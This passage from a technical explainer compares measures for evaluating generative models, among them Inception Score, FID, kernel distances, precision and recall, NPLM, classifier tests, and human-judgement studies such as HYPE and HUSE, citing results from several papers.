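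Content classifiers can also miss a severe loss of variety. In another experiment, Simionescu and Costa labelled 10,000 artificial data points as typical or unusual and gradually replaced the generated ones with duplicates. Quality stayed at 1.00 because a classifier could still learn the distinction from the duplicates, while indistinguishability fell from 0.24 to 0. In a different task, they replaced the samples in each class with copies of a single example, and both scores fell.

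Quality also depends on the classifier, and for images they used a collection of decision trees. A classifier that does poorly even when trained on real data may not benefit from the variety that the generator has lost. Indistinguishability has another weakness here, because it compares generated samples with the same real samples the generator trained on, so copying them improves the score. In their controlled experiments, adding copies of the training data usually raised Indistinguishability and left Quality roughly unchanged.

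Simionescu and Costa therefore added a third score, Utility. It is the improvement in a content classifier from adding generated samples to its real training data, divided by the improvement from adding the same number of new real samples. Copies lower this score because they add little new information to the training data. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model in the table had a Utility of 0.25, while StyleGAN2 and DCGAN both scored 0.

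## Comparison with Inception Score, FID and other feature statistics

Most papers on image generation report statistics computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network, and rarely the accuracy of a real-versus-generated classifier. These statistics require no new training, and the same network is used to score every model, so the scores are easy to compare.

### Inception Score and FID

The Inception Score uses Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, the network gives every class y a probability p(y|x). The average of these probabilities over all the generated images is the model's overall mix of classes, p(y). The score is

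IS = exp( average over x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) )

The Inception Score is high when the Inception network gives one class a high probability for each image and that class varies from image to image. If a model makes bedrooms and kitchens equally often and the network assigns each image to its class with probability 1, the score is 2. With nine bedrooms for every kitchen, it is about 1.38.

The Inception Score formula doesn't use any real images, so a higher score doesn't mean a closer match to the training data. If the training photographs had nine bedrooms for every kitchen, a model that learned this mix would score 1.38, and a model that wrongly made equal numbers would score 2. A model that only repeated one perfect image per class would get the maximum score of 1,000. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an Inception Score of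 232 for 50,000 real ImageNet photographs and 399 for the output of one of their generators.

FID does use real images. It takes three steps:

1. Pass the real and generated images through Inception-v3 and keep 2,048 numbers, or features, for each image.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set.
3. Combine them, with r for real and g for generated:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

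FID is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians with the means and covariances of the real and generated images' Inception features. With features other than Inception's, it is usually called a Fréchet distance. For a single feature it reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. A model of men's heights with the right average but a standard deviation of 5 cm instead of 7 has a Fréchet distance of 4. In millimetres the distance would be 400, whereas the best classifier distinguishes real heights from generated ones with 58.1% accuracy in either unit.

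### Kernel distances

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can take in more than means and covariances. It relies on a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two samples are. If x and x′ are two different real samples and y and y′ two different generated ones, then

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

When both sets follow the same distribution, a real sample is on average as similar to a generated one as to another real one, and the terms cancel.

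The kernel determines which differences the MMD can detect. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) illustrates this with one-dimensional data. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the MMD is the difference between the two averages. Kernels that include higher powers of x and y also compare the variances, the skewness and so on. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), covers all of these, and its MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. But the tester has to choose the width σ. The MMD approaches zero if σ is tiny, because no two samples count as similar, and also if σ is huge, because all of them do. A common choice is the median distance between samples.

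The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is the MMD computed on Inception features, usually with the cubic kernel (x·y/d + 1)³, where d is the number of features.

### A score of zero for the wrong distribution

Suppose the real data are fair coin flips recorded as −1 or +1, and a model generates numbers from a standard normal distribution. Both distributions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance computed from these statistics is 0. But a normal variable equals −1 or +1 with probability 0, so the total variation distance is 1 and the best classifier is always right. Even a cruder classifier that labels a value as real whenever it is within 0.01 of −1 or +1 is 99.5% accurate.

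The cubic kernel cannot detect this difference either. The averages of x, x² and x³ are 0, 1 and 0 for both distributions, so the MMD is zero. The average of x⁴ is 1 for the coin and 3 for the normal distribution, so a kernel with fourth powers would detect the difference, as would a Gaussian kernel.

Real image features are not Gaussian either. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (Jia, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are often skewed or have several peaks. The features also lose information, because networks trained to recognise objects discard some texture. Jia and colleagues add that most of these networks average their features over the whole picture, which blurs local flaws. A faint grid in the generated images may therefore barely change the FID, even though a classifier given the pixels would detect it in every image.

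In an extreme case, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, froze a generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images, solely to lower the FID. The noise left visible artefacts, but the FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They did not train a real-versus-generated classifier on the results, but such classifiers easily detect this kind of fixed pattern.

A Fréchet distance can also be more sensitive than a classifier's AUC, as it was for the missing heavy jets described earlier.

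### What a perfect model would score

If a model is perfect, a classifier's expected held-out accuracy is one half, whatever the data and the number of samples. A perfect model's expected FID is above zero and depends on both. Sampling error makes the two estimated means and covariances differ even when the distributions are the same, and because the formula squares these differences, they don't average out.

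For example, suppose two sets of n samples come from the same distribution, with 100 independent features that each have a standard deviation of 1. The Fréchet distance between the sets averages about 5,250/n, so a perfect model would score about 0.5 with 10,000 samples and about 1.05 with 5,000. A faulty model whose feature means were all off by 0.05 would have a true distance of 0.25 and would score about 0.8 with 10,000 samples, so it would appear better than the perfect model scored with 5,000.

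Using the same number of images for every model helps control for FID's finite-sample bias, but Bischoff and colleagues note that the bias also depends on the model. Some researchers compute FID at several sample sizes and extrapolate to an infinite sample. KID doesn't have this problem, because its usual estimate averages zero at any sample size when the two distributions are identical.

The simplest remedy is to compare real data with real data. Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with its training set and got an FID of 1.68. Several generators now score lower, and one of theirs reached 0.72. These lower scores mean that the generated images' feature means and covariances are closer to the training set's than those of the validation photographs are, not that the images are more realistic than photographs. The 1.68 may reflect small differences in how the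 two ImageNet sets were created, as well as sampling error.

A baseline can also reveal that a measure has failed. Bischoff and colleagues found a lower FID between ImageNet's dog pictures and its other pictures than between two sets of pictures without dogs. The sliced Wasserstein distance, the MMD and a classifier, all applied to the same Inception features, correctly showed a larger difference when dogs were compared with other pictures.

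A permutation test can give FID a p-value, but it can't restore information that the features have lost.

### Choosing the features

Researchers have therefore looked for better features than Inception's. *FeaTok*, an October 2026 paper on image generation, cites Stein and colleagues (2023) for the finding that Inception features can rank modern generators wrongly and that DINOv2 features agree better with human judgments. So it reports an average over six networks, a score that Yang and colleagues introduced in April 2026. For each network, they divide the Fréchet distance between the generated images and the training set by the distance between the validation photographs and the training set, so real images score 1.

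Yang and colleagues found how much the choice matters by training a generator to reduce the Fréchet distance directly, using different networks. Some of their results:

| Features used for the extra training | FID | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |
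| *Real validation photographs* | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 features worsened the FID but improved the average ratio. For another generator, JiT-H, training on Inception features lowered the FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but raised the average ratio from 7.66 to 10.18.

The average is biased toward two of the six networks, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. They account for two thirds of the original generator's score of 13.70, so improving on them changes the average much more than improving on Inception. Yang and colleagues warn that the score depends on the choice of networks and still compares only means and covariances.

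A better feature network doesn't solve the problem alone. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to match real images only in DINOv2's features. Its distance in those features fell from 1.81 to 1.01, on a scale where real images score 1.00. Some of its images of lizards could pass for photographs, but its typewriters still had implausible keys. Feng and colleagues judge generators by the sliced Wasserstein distance averaged over 14 networks, again scaled so that real images score 1. Their best one-step generator scores 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the previous best.

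The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids FID's Gaussian assumption. It projects both samples onto a random line, sorts the projected values, and averages the gaps between values of equal rank. It then repeats this for many lines and averages the results.

Once researchers train a model against a fixed set of features, its remaining errors are mostly ones that those features can't detect. A real-versus-generated classifier is less vulnerable to this problem because the tester trains a new one on each model's output. Gao and colleagues brought this advantage to the Fréchet distance. While the generator learns to reduce the distance, a second network, like a GAN's discriminator, learns features that increase it. They had to standardise these features using the real images' means and covariances, because otherwise the second network could increase the distance just by making its outputs larger.

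Jia and colleagues went in a different direction and replaced the features with tokens. A tokenizer is a network that compresses an image into a short list of codes from which it can rebuild the picture, so it has to keep some texture. Theirs turns each image into 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their Codebook Histogram Distance first compares how often each token occurs in the two sets:

distance = √( ½ × sum over tokens of (√h_r − √h_g)² )

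Here h_r and h_g are a given token's share of all real tokens and of all generated tokens. The metric averages this distance with the same distance computed for pairs of neighbouring tokens. On 1,000 images, the average rose steadily as noise was added or blocks of the picture were shuffled. But the metric pools the tokens of all the images, so it can't detect that distant parts of an image are wrongly combined if each part and its surroundings occur at the right rate overall.

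### Precision, recall and hubs

Precision and recall distinguish a model that makes bad images from one that leaves good ones out, which a single distance can't do. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside at least one ball around a real sample in feature space, where each ball reaches as far as that sample's k-th nearest real neighbour. Recall is the share of real samples that fall inside at least one ball around a generated sample, where each ball reaches as far as that sample's k-th nearest generated neighbour.

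Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, showed that these precision and recall scores fail to detect when two distributions are identical. In Yang and colleagues' evaluation, real validation photographs had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.66, and several generators had higher precision. Naeem and colleagues proposed replacing the scores with density and coverage. Density counts how many of the balls around real samples each generated sample falls into, and coverage is the share of those balls that contain a generated sample. Coverage has a predictable value for a perfect model. With k = 5 and equal numbers of real and generated samples, a ball is empty only if the five samples nearest its centre are all real, which happens about one time in 32, so coverage should be about 97%.

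*Position* (Räisä and colleagues, 2025) tested the existing measures of fidelity and diversity with simple checks and concluded that all of them are flawed. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) reports that every measure failed at least 40% of those checks, and traces many of the failures to "hubness". In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while many points are among the nearest neighbours of none.

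Precision and coverage can be badly misleading in high dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 1,000 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √1,000, or 32, from the centre, in directions almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, two samples are typically about 45 apart, and even a sample's nearest neighbours among 10,000 others are about 41 away. The centre is closer to every sample than that, so if a model always returned the central point, its output would lie inside the nearest-neighbour ball around every sample and get a perfect score for both precision and coverage. A classifier could immediately identify this output by its distance from the centre.

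Salvy and colleagues correct for hubs by rescaling the distances until every real sample is equally far, on average, from its neighbours. They then scale each generated sample using only its real neighbours, and discard it if its scaling factor differs too much from theirs. Out of 30 checks, the correction raised the number passed from 18 to 23 for an improved version of density and from 18 to 22 for an improved version of coverage. Ordinary precision passed 11 and recall 7.

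The correction also reversed a result for an actual image generator. "Guidance" is a setting that makes images more typical of their class but less varied, so coverage should fall when it is on. Turning it on raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.83 without the correction, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.55 with the correction.

### The New Physics Learning Machine

Physicists have compared statistics like these with the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM), the classifier-based test mentioned earlier, which they first developed to search collision data for unknown particles. It starts with a reference sample of size n and a test sample of size m, usually real data and a model's output. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and its output f(x) estimates log(q(x)/p(x)), where p is the density of the reference distribution and q that of the test distribution. The classifier is a weighted sum of Gaussian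 bumps centred on thousands of the data points, which is faster to train than a neural network. The test statistic is

t = 2 × [ sum of f(x) over the test sample − (m/n) × sum of (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference sample ]

If f were exactly right, the second sum would average zero, because q/p has an average of 1 over the reference distribution. The first would average m times the KL divergence of q from p, so t is roughly 2m times that divergence. Unlike accuracy, t gives more weight to samples that clearly come from one distribution than to samples that could come from either.

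NPLM computes t on the same data that trained the classifier. This is valid because its calibration retrains the classifier, as a full-permutation test does. The tester chooses the number and width of the bumps using only reference data, so the choice can't favour or penalise the model under test.

The test result depends on which sample serves as the reference. Cappelli and colleagues tested normalizing flows trained on 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 samples of the four-dimensional mixture described earlier. With the true distribution as the reference, the median z was 9.9, 4.8 and 1.9. With the model as the reference, it was 7.3, 3.0 and 1.0. They suggest that the flows generate some samples where real data hardly ever occur, and that these samples are easiest to detect when the reference is real data.

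For a model that leaves out part of the data, using the model as the reference should work better. The KL divergence for the model without beaches is only log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, when real photographs are the reference, but it is infinite when the model is the reference.

### Comparisons of power

*Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) developed a way to compare tests by distorting a dataset by an adjustable amount and finding the smallest distortion at which a test's average result reaches the threshold for rejection. The paper found that tests built from one-dimensional comparisons were about as sensitive as Fréchet and kernel distances and required much less computation. One of these tests runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison on each feature separately and averages the results.

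A year later, Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) added NPLM in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*. The table gives the smallest distortion that some of their tests could detect in simulated jets, with 20,000 samples from each distribution and a 5% false alarm rate. Lower is better, and each distortion has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The first three rows describe each jet by 3 overall features, and the other rows by 90 features of its particles.

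| Distortion | Sliced Wasserstein | Averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Fréchet | MMD | NPLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted averages (3 features) | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.106 | 0.00005 |
| Weaker correlations (3) | 0.083 | not detected | 0.009 | 0.134 | 0.002 |
| Added noise (3) | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.095 | 0.320 | 0.012 |
| Weaker correlations (90) | 0.052 | not detected | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
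| Added noise (90) | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.066 | 0.355 | 0.114 |
| Values raised to a power below 1 (90) | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.059 |

With 3 features, NPLM performed far better than the other methods on every distortion tested. The averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test could not detect weakened correlations between features because it compares one feature at a time. For the same reason, it would miss the independent shuffling of a table's columns, even if some of the resulting rows described retired six-year-olds.

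Grossi and colleagues conclude that NPLM is typically the best or second-best test and has no specific failures. But with 90 features, it came third on three of the seven distortions and near the bottom on another, and the Fréchet distance detected a weakening of correlations at less than a quarter of the distortion NPLM needed. They attribute this to NPLM's Gaussian bumps, which work less well in many dimensions, so a neural network classifier might do better.

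Artificial data with known densities also allow a comparison with the exact likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test possible. On correlated Gaussians in 20 dimensions, that test detected shifts of 0.011 in the means. NPLM, the classifier-based test, needed shifts of 0.054, about five times as large, and the other tests needed 0.070 to 0.084.

NPLM was also much slower than the other tests. In the four cases Grossi and colleagues timed, one NPLM test took between 4.4 and 6.2 seconds, and each of the others took between 0.011 and 1.4 seconds. Calibration repeats the test many times, which multiplies the difference. For the 20-dimensional Gaussians, 10,000 runs took more than 12 hours with NPLM and less than two minutes with the averaged Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They suggest using the quick tests while developing a model and NPLM for the final check.

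### When the measures disagree

Bischoff and colleagues compared a neural network C2ST with the other distances. In one experiment, two normal distributions differed only in the first of up to 1,000 dimensions, where their averages were one standard deviation apart. With 10,000 samples, only the classifier detected this difference consistently. The sliced Wasserstein distance has trouble because it projects the data onto random lines. In 1,000 dimensions, a random line is nearly at right angles to the first dimension, so a shift of one standard deviation typically shrinks to about 0.03. But their classifier experiments took 150 to 1,500 seconds, compared with 0.3 to 1.5 seconds for the sliced Wasserstein distance.

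The classifier did worse than the other measures when data were scarce. Bischoff and colleagues tested a model of how long a monkey takes to make a decision, using about 200 held-out decision times. The classifier's accuracy was around 50%, while the sliced Wasserstein distance and the MMD both indicated a difference. On chest X-rays, a GAN's images were close to real ones by the other measures, but the classifier separated them easily.

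Different measures can also rank models differently. Bischoff and colleagues evaluated nine image generators against ImageNet, using Inception features throughout. Two of them, the diffusion model GENIE and a consistency model, had trained on ImageNet at the resolution of the test:

| Measure (lower is better) | GENIE | Consistency model |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 0.023 | 0.022 |
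| Accuracy, neural network classifier | 72% | 77% |
| Accuracy, nearest-neighbour classifier | 70% | 69% |

The differences are small, except for the neural network's. The results from FID and the neural network differed more for Midjourney. Its FID of 10 was the second lowest among the five text-to-image models, but the neural network identified its images with 95% accuracy, compared with 85% or 86% for the other four. The images from all five models came from GenImage, so the earlier caution about using ImageNet as the reference also applies here.

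The table below compares the measures, including the two kinds of classifier.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Cost | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | Unrecognisable images, too few classes | Lost variety within a class, any mismatch with real data | Low | A network that knows the classes |
| FID | Changes in feature means and covariances, including many missing classes | Other changes in shape, anything the features discard | Low | Thousands of images, a real-versus-real baseline |
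| MMD and KID | With a Gaussian kernel, any change in the features, given enough data | With a cubic kernel, changes that appear only in fourth or higher powers | Low to moderate | A suitable kernel and width |
| Precision and recall | Unrealistic samples and missing kinds, separately | Wrong proportions, and many faults in high dimensions | Moderate | Good features, a correction for hubs |
| Sliced Wasserstein | Broad differences | Differences in only a few of many dimensions | Very low | Enough random lines |
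| NPLM | Most differences in a few dimensions, including wrong combinations | Some subtle differences in many dimensions | High, mostly for calibration | Plenty of reference data |
| Real-versus-generated classifier | Any difference it can learn, including invisible artefacts | Very rare faults, and how serious a fault is | High, with new training for each model | Held-out data, matched files, a positive control |
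| Content classifier | Wrong class proportions, lost variety that affects the task | Faults that don't affect the labels | Low for counting, high for retraining | Labelled real data |

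## Comparison with human judgement

People can also judge generated samples directly. In the usual experiment, a person sees one image at a time, half of them real and half generated, and says which each one is. This makes the person a classifier, so the earlier bounds apply. If people are right 67% of the time, the total variation distance (TV) is at least 0.34. If they do no better than chance, the two distributions may still be far apart, because a trained network might find differences that people miss.

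### What people can and cannot find

The best possible classifier compares an image's density in the real data, p(x), with its density under the model, q(x). People have a good sense of p(x) from years of looking at faces and kitchens, so they notice a sixth finger or garbled lettering. But they know very little about q(x), so they can't tell that a model makes some kinds of image too often and others never.

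*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) gives an extreme example in which every sentence in a collection is equally likely, but a model always returns the same one. A judge who doesn't know that the model repeats itself can only check whether the sentence belongs in the collection, which it does. The judge therefore does no better than guessing, just as with a perfect model.

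A human judge would notice the same sentence appearing fifty times, but a missing subject is much harder to notice. Suppose 1% of real photographs show a lighthouse. A batch of 100 images from a perfect model contains no lighthouse 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a batch of 300 contains none 5% of the time. A small batch without lighthouses is therefore weak evidence that the model can't make them.

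If a subject is missing from 300 generated images, that is good evidence that the model underproduces it only if the reviewer decided in advance to look for that subject, such as lighthouses. If there are 50 subjects that each appear in 1% of photographs, a typical batch of 300 images from a perfect model will lack two or three of them, and a reviewer who looks for gaps will find these. To keep the chance of any false alarm across the 50 subjects at 5%, the reviewer needs about 690 images. It is usually easier to have a content classifier count the subjects in thousands of images.

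### The birthday-paradox test

People can help measure diversity if they look for duplicates instead of flaws. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test on the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. The test has four steps:

1. Generate a batch of s images.
2. Use software to pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
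3. Have a person check whether any of these pairs are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the batch size that contains a duplicate about half the time.

The software makes the task manageable, since a batch of 400 images contains 79,800 pairs. If a model produces N distinct images equally often, the chance of a duplicate is about

1 − exp(−s² / 2N)

This reaches 50% when s is about 1.18√N. Arora and Zhang use the simpler rule that N is about s².

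For a DCGAN trained on CelebA's 200,000 or so faces, a sample of about 400 images was enough to find duplicates, which suggests the model can produce at most 160,000 distinct faces. ALI needed about 1,000 images, which suggests about a million. The more exact formula gives about 115,000 for the DCGAN and 720,000 for ALI. The DCGAN could apparently make fewer distinct faces than its training set had photographs, but it was not simply copying them, because the closest training images looked different from the duplicates.

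Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of different sizes. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theory described earlier about networks of limited size.

The test is also good at catching a program that replays stored photographs, because its batches can contain repeats. If the program stores 10,000 photographs, a batch of 118 contains a repeat about half the time.

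The estimate of N assumes that all the images are equally likely. If a model produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other image, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate about 61% of the time, even though the model can produce an unlimited number of different images. Arora and Zhang reply that such a model is faulty anyway. The test also needs clear images. It didn't work on variational autoencoders because their faces were too blurry to compare. On DCGAN's bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images that shared a noise pattern.

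For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a sample of 50 car pictures contained a duplicate half the time. But Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that CIFAR-10 itself contains many duplicates, so a tester should run the same procedure on real images. A model that never generates pictures of beaches will also pass the duplicate test if it generates enough different pictures of everything else.

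### HYPE

Researchers used to test realism informally, sometimes acting as the judges themselves. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) aimed to standardise the procedure, with a timed and an untimed version.

The timed version measures how long a person needs to see an image to classify it. Each image is followed by distorted patterns that stop the eye from retaining it. Exposure starts at 500 milliseconds, then gets shorter if the person keeps answering correctly and longer after mistakes, staying between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Each person judges three blocks of 150 images, and the score is the average of the most common exposure time in each block.

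In the untimed version, each person judges 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit, and the score is the share of wrong answers. A score of 50% means that people can only guess. These are the results for CelebA faces of 64 by 64 pixels:

| GAN | Exposure needed | Wrong answers | Wrong on generated faces | Wrong on real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, truncated | 439 ms | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% |
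| ProGAN | 364 ms | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% |
| BEGAN | about 100 ms | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| WGAN-GP | about 100 ms | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% |

People judged 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces and 60.7% of real faces to be real, so they could not tell the two apart. They easily recognised BEGAN's faces as generated, and the tests with content classifiers had also shown that these faces lacked variety.

Zhou and colleagues hired 30 people for each model through a crowdsourcing site and paid a bonus for each correct answer. To qualify, people had to classify at least 65% of both real and generated images correctly in a trial run. The timed and untimed versions of the test ranked the GANs in the same order, but the timed version took an hour per person and cost about $360 per model, compared with ten minutes and $60 for the untimed version.

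On larger faces from FFHQ, people were wrong about StyleGAN's ordinary output 19.0% of the time, and 27.6% of the time with truncation. But truncation reduces variety, and it worsened the FID from 4.4 to 13.8. The two measures rank the outputs differently because people judged only how convincing each face was, while FID also depends on how much the faces vary.

### People, FID and diffusion models

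Stein and colleagues used a similar design on a much larger scale. They tested 41 generative models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ or LSUN bedrooms, and collected over 207,000 answers from 1,036 paid participants. At least 25 people judged each model. Each participant saw images from only one model, mixed with images from its training set, and knew that half were real. After 40 practice images, they judged 200 more and saw the right answer after each one.

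This design compares each model with real images rather than with other models, so researchers can add a new model without repeating the earlier tests. The practice and feedback also give participants a chance to learn the model's typical flaws.

Diffusion models fooled people most often on every dataset except FFHQ, where they did about as well as GANs. But FID often ranked them below GANs. The results for bedrooms show the disagreement:

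| Model | Type | FID (lower is better) | Wrong answers (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 3.58 | 20.9% |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |
| Consistency model | Consistency | 8.27 | 15.5% |

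Stein and colleagues tested whether people mistook the diffusion models' images for real because the models made only a narrow range of safe pictures, which would have justified a worse FID. They measured diversity on ImageNet with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different images in a set. Most diffusion models came closer to the diversity of the real images than GigaGAN did, yet GigaGAN had a better FID. Stein and colleagues therefore mainly blame the Inception features and recommend DINOv2's instead.

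The study uses human error as the "ground truth" for realism, but human error would be a poor ground truth for the whole distribution. Compared with weak guidance, strong guidance of the diffusion model DiT raised people's error rate from 28.6% to 33.0% but made the images within each class less varied. A measure that agreed perfectly with people would have given the less varied version a better score, whereas the DINOv2 distance gave the more varied version a better score.

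### People and classifiers on the same task

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers and 2,203 students the same real FFHQ photographs and StyleGAN2 faces. The students were right 49% of the time and judged 69% of the generated faces to be real. A ready-made neural network for detecting GAN images was 97% accurate, which implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.94.

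The students' result does not mean that StyleGAN2's faces always fool people. In Stein and colleagues' study, participants were right 78.5% of the time in a test using faces from a close relative of StyleGAN2, also trained on FFHQ. They had practice and feedback, and saw a random sample of the model's output. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, by contrast, removed generated faces with visible flaws. That is reasonable for studying deception, because a deceiver would do the same, but it makes the generator look better than it is.

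Human accuracy varies widely between studies, partly because they use different images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used difficult Midjourney pictures and found an average accuracy of 54%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) reports that over 12,500 people were right 62% of the time in an online quiz by Microsoft researchers. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's detector has a success rate of 95%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), the share of people who recognised a generated image ranged from 32% to 99%, depending on the image.

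The results also depend on who the judges are. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,667 adults with 19 general-purpose AI models on FFHQ photographs and versions of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The adults' average accuracy was 85%, but it fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties. The best AI model, released in July 2026, reached 92.8% after seeing only four labelled examples. A classifier trained on thousands of images from the same two generators would probably do better.

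However, people sometimes do better than classifiers. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also tested manipulated videos, on which people were 63% accurate and a detector trained on other videos was only 49% accurate. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested recent video generators with five-second silent clips of people speaking. Viewers correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated ones. Nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces mostly did little better than chance.

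| Material | People | Automatic detection |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97%, ready-made GAN detector |
| Manipulated videos (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49%, detector trained on other videos |
| ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 85% | 93%, best of 19 general-purpose models |
| Clips from seven video generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 64% | 64%, best of nine detectors trained on older fakes |

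The failures on video are weak evidence about how well a C2ST would work, because a C2ST always trains a new classifier. One detector had an AUC of 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, far below 0.5, so it usually scored the generated clips as more real than the real ones. A newly trained classifier could learn to reverse that order, which would give an AUC of 0.864. When Shykula and colleagues retrained another detector on a small set of clips from a different generator, its AUC on Grok Imagine clips rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

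The results for the generator LTX 2.3 show most clearly how people and classifiers can differ. When it animated the first frame of a real video, viewers called 25.2% of the generated clips fake, compared with 24.0% of real clips. Yet three of the detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84, and the highest implies a TV of at least 0.43. The detectors found a difference that viewers evidently could hardly see, though some of it could come from how the real clips had been processed before Shykula and colleagues collected them.

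### Which target matters

An image is realistic if a viewer would accept it as a photograph. For the model's distribution to equal the data distribution, each kind of image must also appear at the right rate, without even a faint artefact that distinguishes it from real images. A model can therefore produce images that all look realistic to people and still have a total variation distance (TV) from the data distribution close to 1.

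Realism usually matters most in an illustration or a film effect, and an invisible grid does no harm. Human judgement is also the right test of whether fake videos will deceive the public. But a physicist who uses simulated particle showers to estimate how often a rare event occurs needs each kind of sample to appear in the right proportion, and so does a hospital that shares synthetic patient records for research. No one will look at most of these samples individually, and a convincing record is of little use if the model generates records like it ten times too often.

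Images for training a content classifier fall somewhere in between, since lost variety usually does more harm there than a faint grid.

### Combining human ratings with model probabilities

Hashimoto and colleagues gave a classifier both kinds of information for models that generate text. For a sentence written in response to a given context, the best possible classifier needs only the sentence's probability in human writing and its probability under the model. Many language models can compute the second exactly. For the first, Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how typical each sentence was, on a scale of 1 to 5. For Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred.

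They call their measure HUSE, for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation:

HUSE = 2 × error rate of a classifier that sees [ log p_model(y|x) / length of y, average human rating of y ]

The classifier labels each sentence by majority vote among the 16 others whose two numbers are closest to its own. A HUSE of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right. With the best possible classifier and the exact probabilities, the score would be 1 − TV.

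Hashimoto and colleagues then repeat the calculation with only the human ratings, which gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. If adding the model's probabilities lowers the error rate, they attribute the drop to a lack of diversity:

HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

One experiment tested a model that writes news headlines at two temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, a word that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely.

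| Temperature | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The lower temperature looks like a great improvement when the classifier uses only human ratings, because its accuracy is then only 54%. When the classifier also uses the model's probabilities, its accuracy rises to 87%. For example, a journalist wrote that the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "shake up front office". People rated this headline as highly as the model's own, but the model gave it a very low probability. The classifier can recognise human headlines by such low probabilities, even though nothing is wrong with any single headline from the model.

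HUSE would also catch a model that only copies its training data, because the model would give new human sentences a probability of zero.

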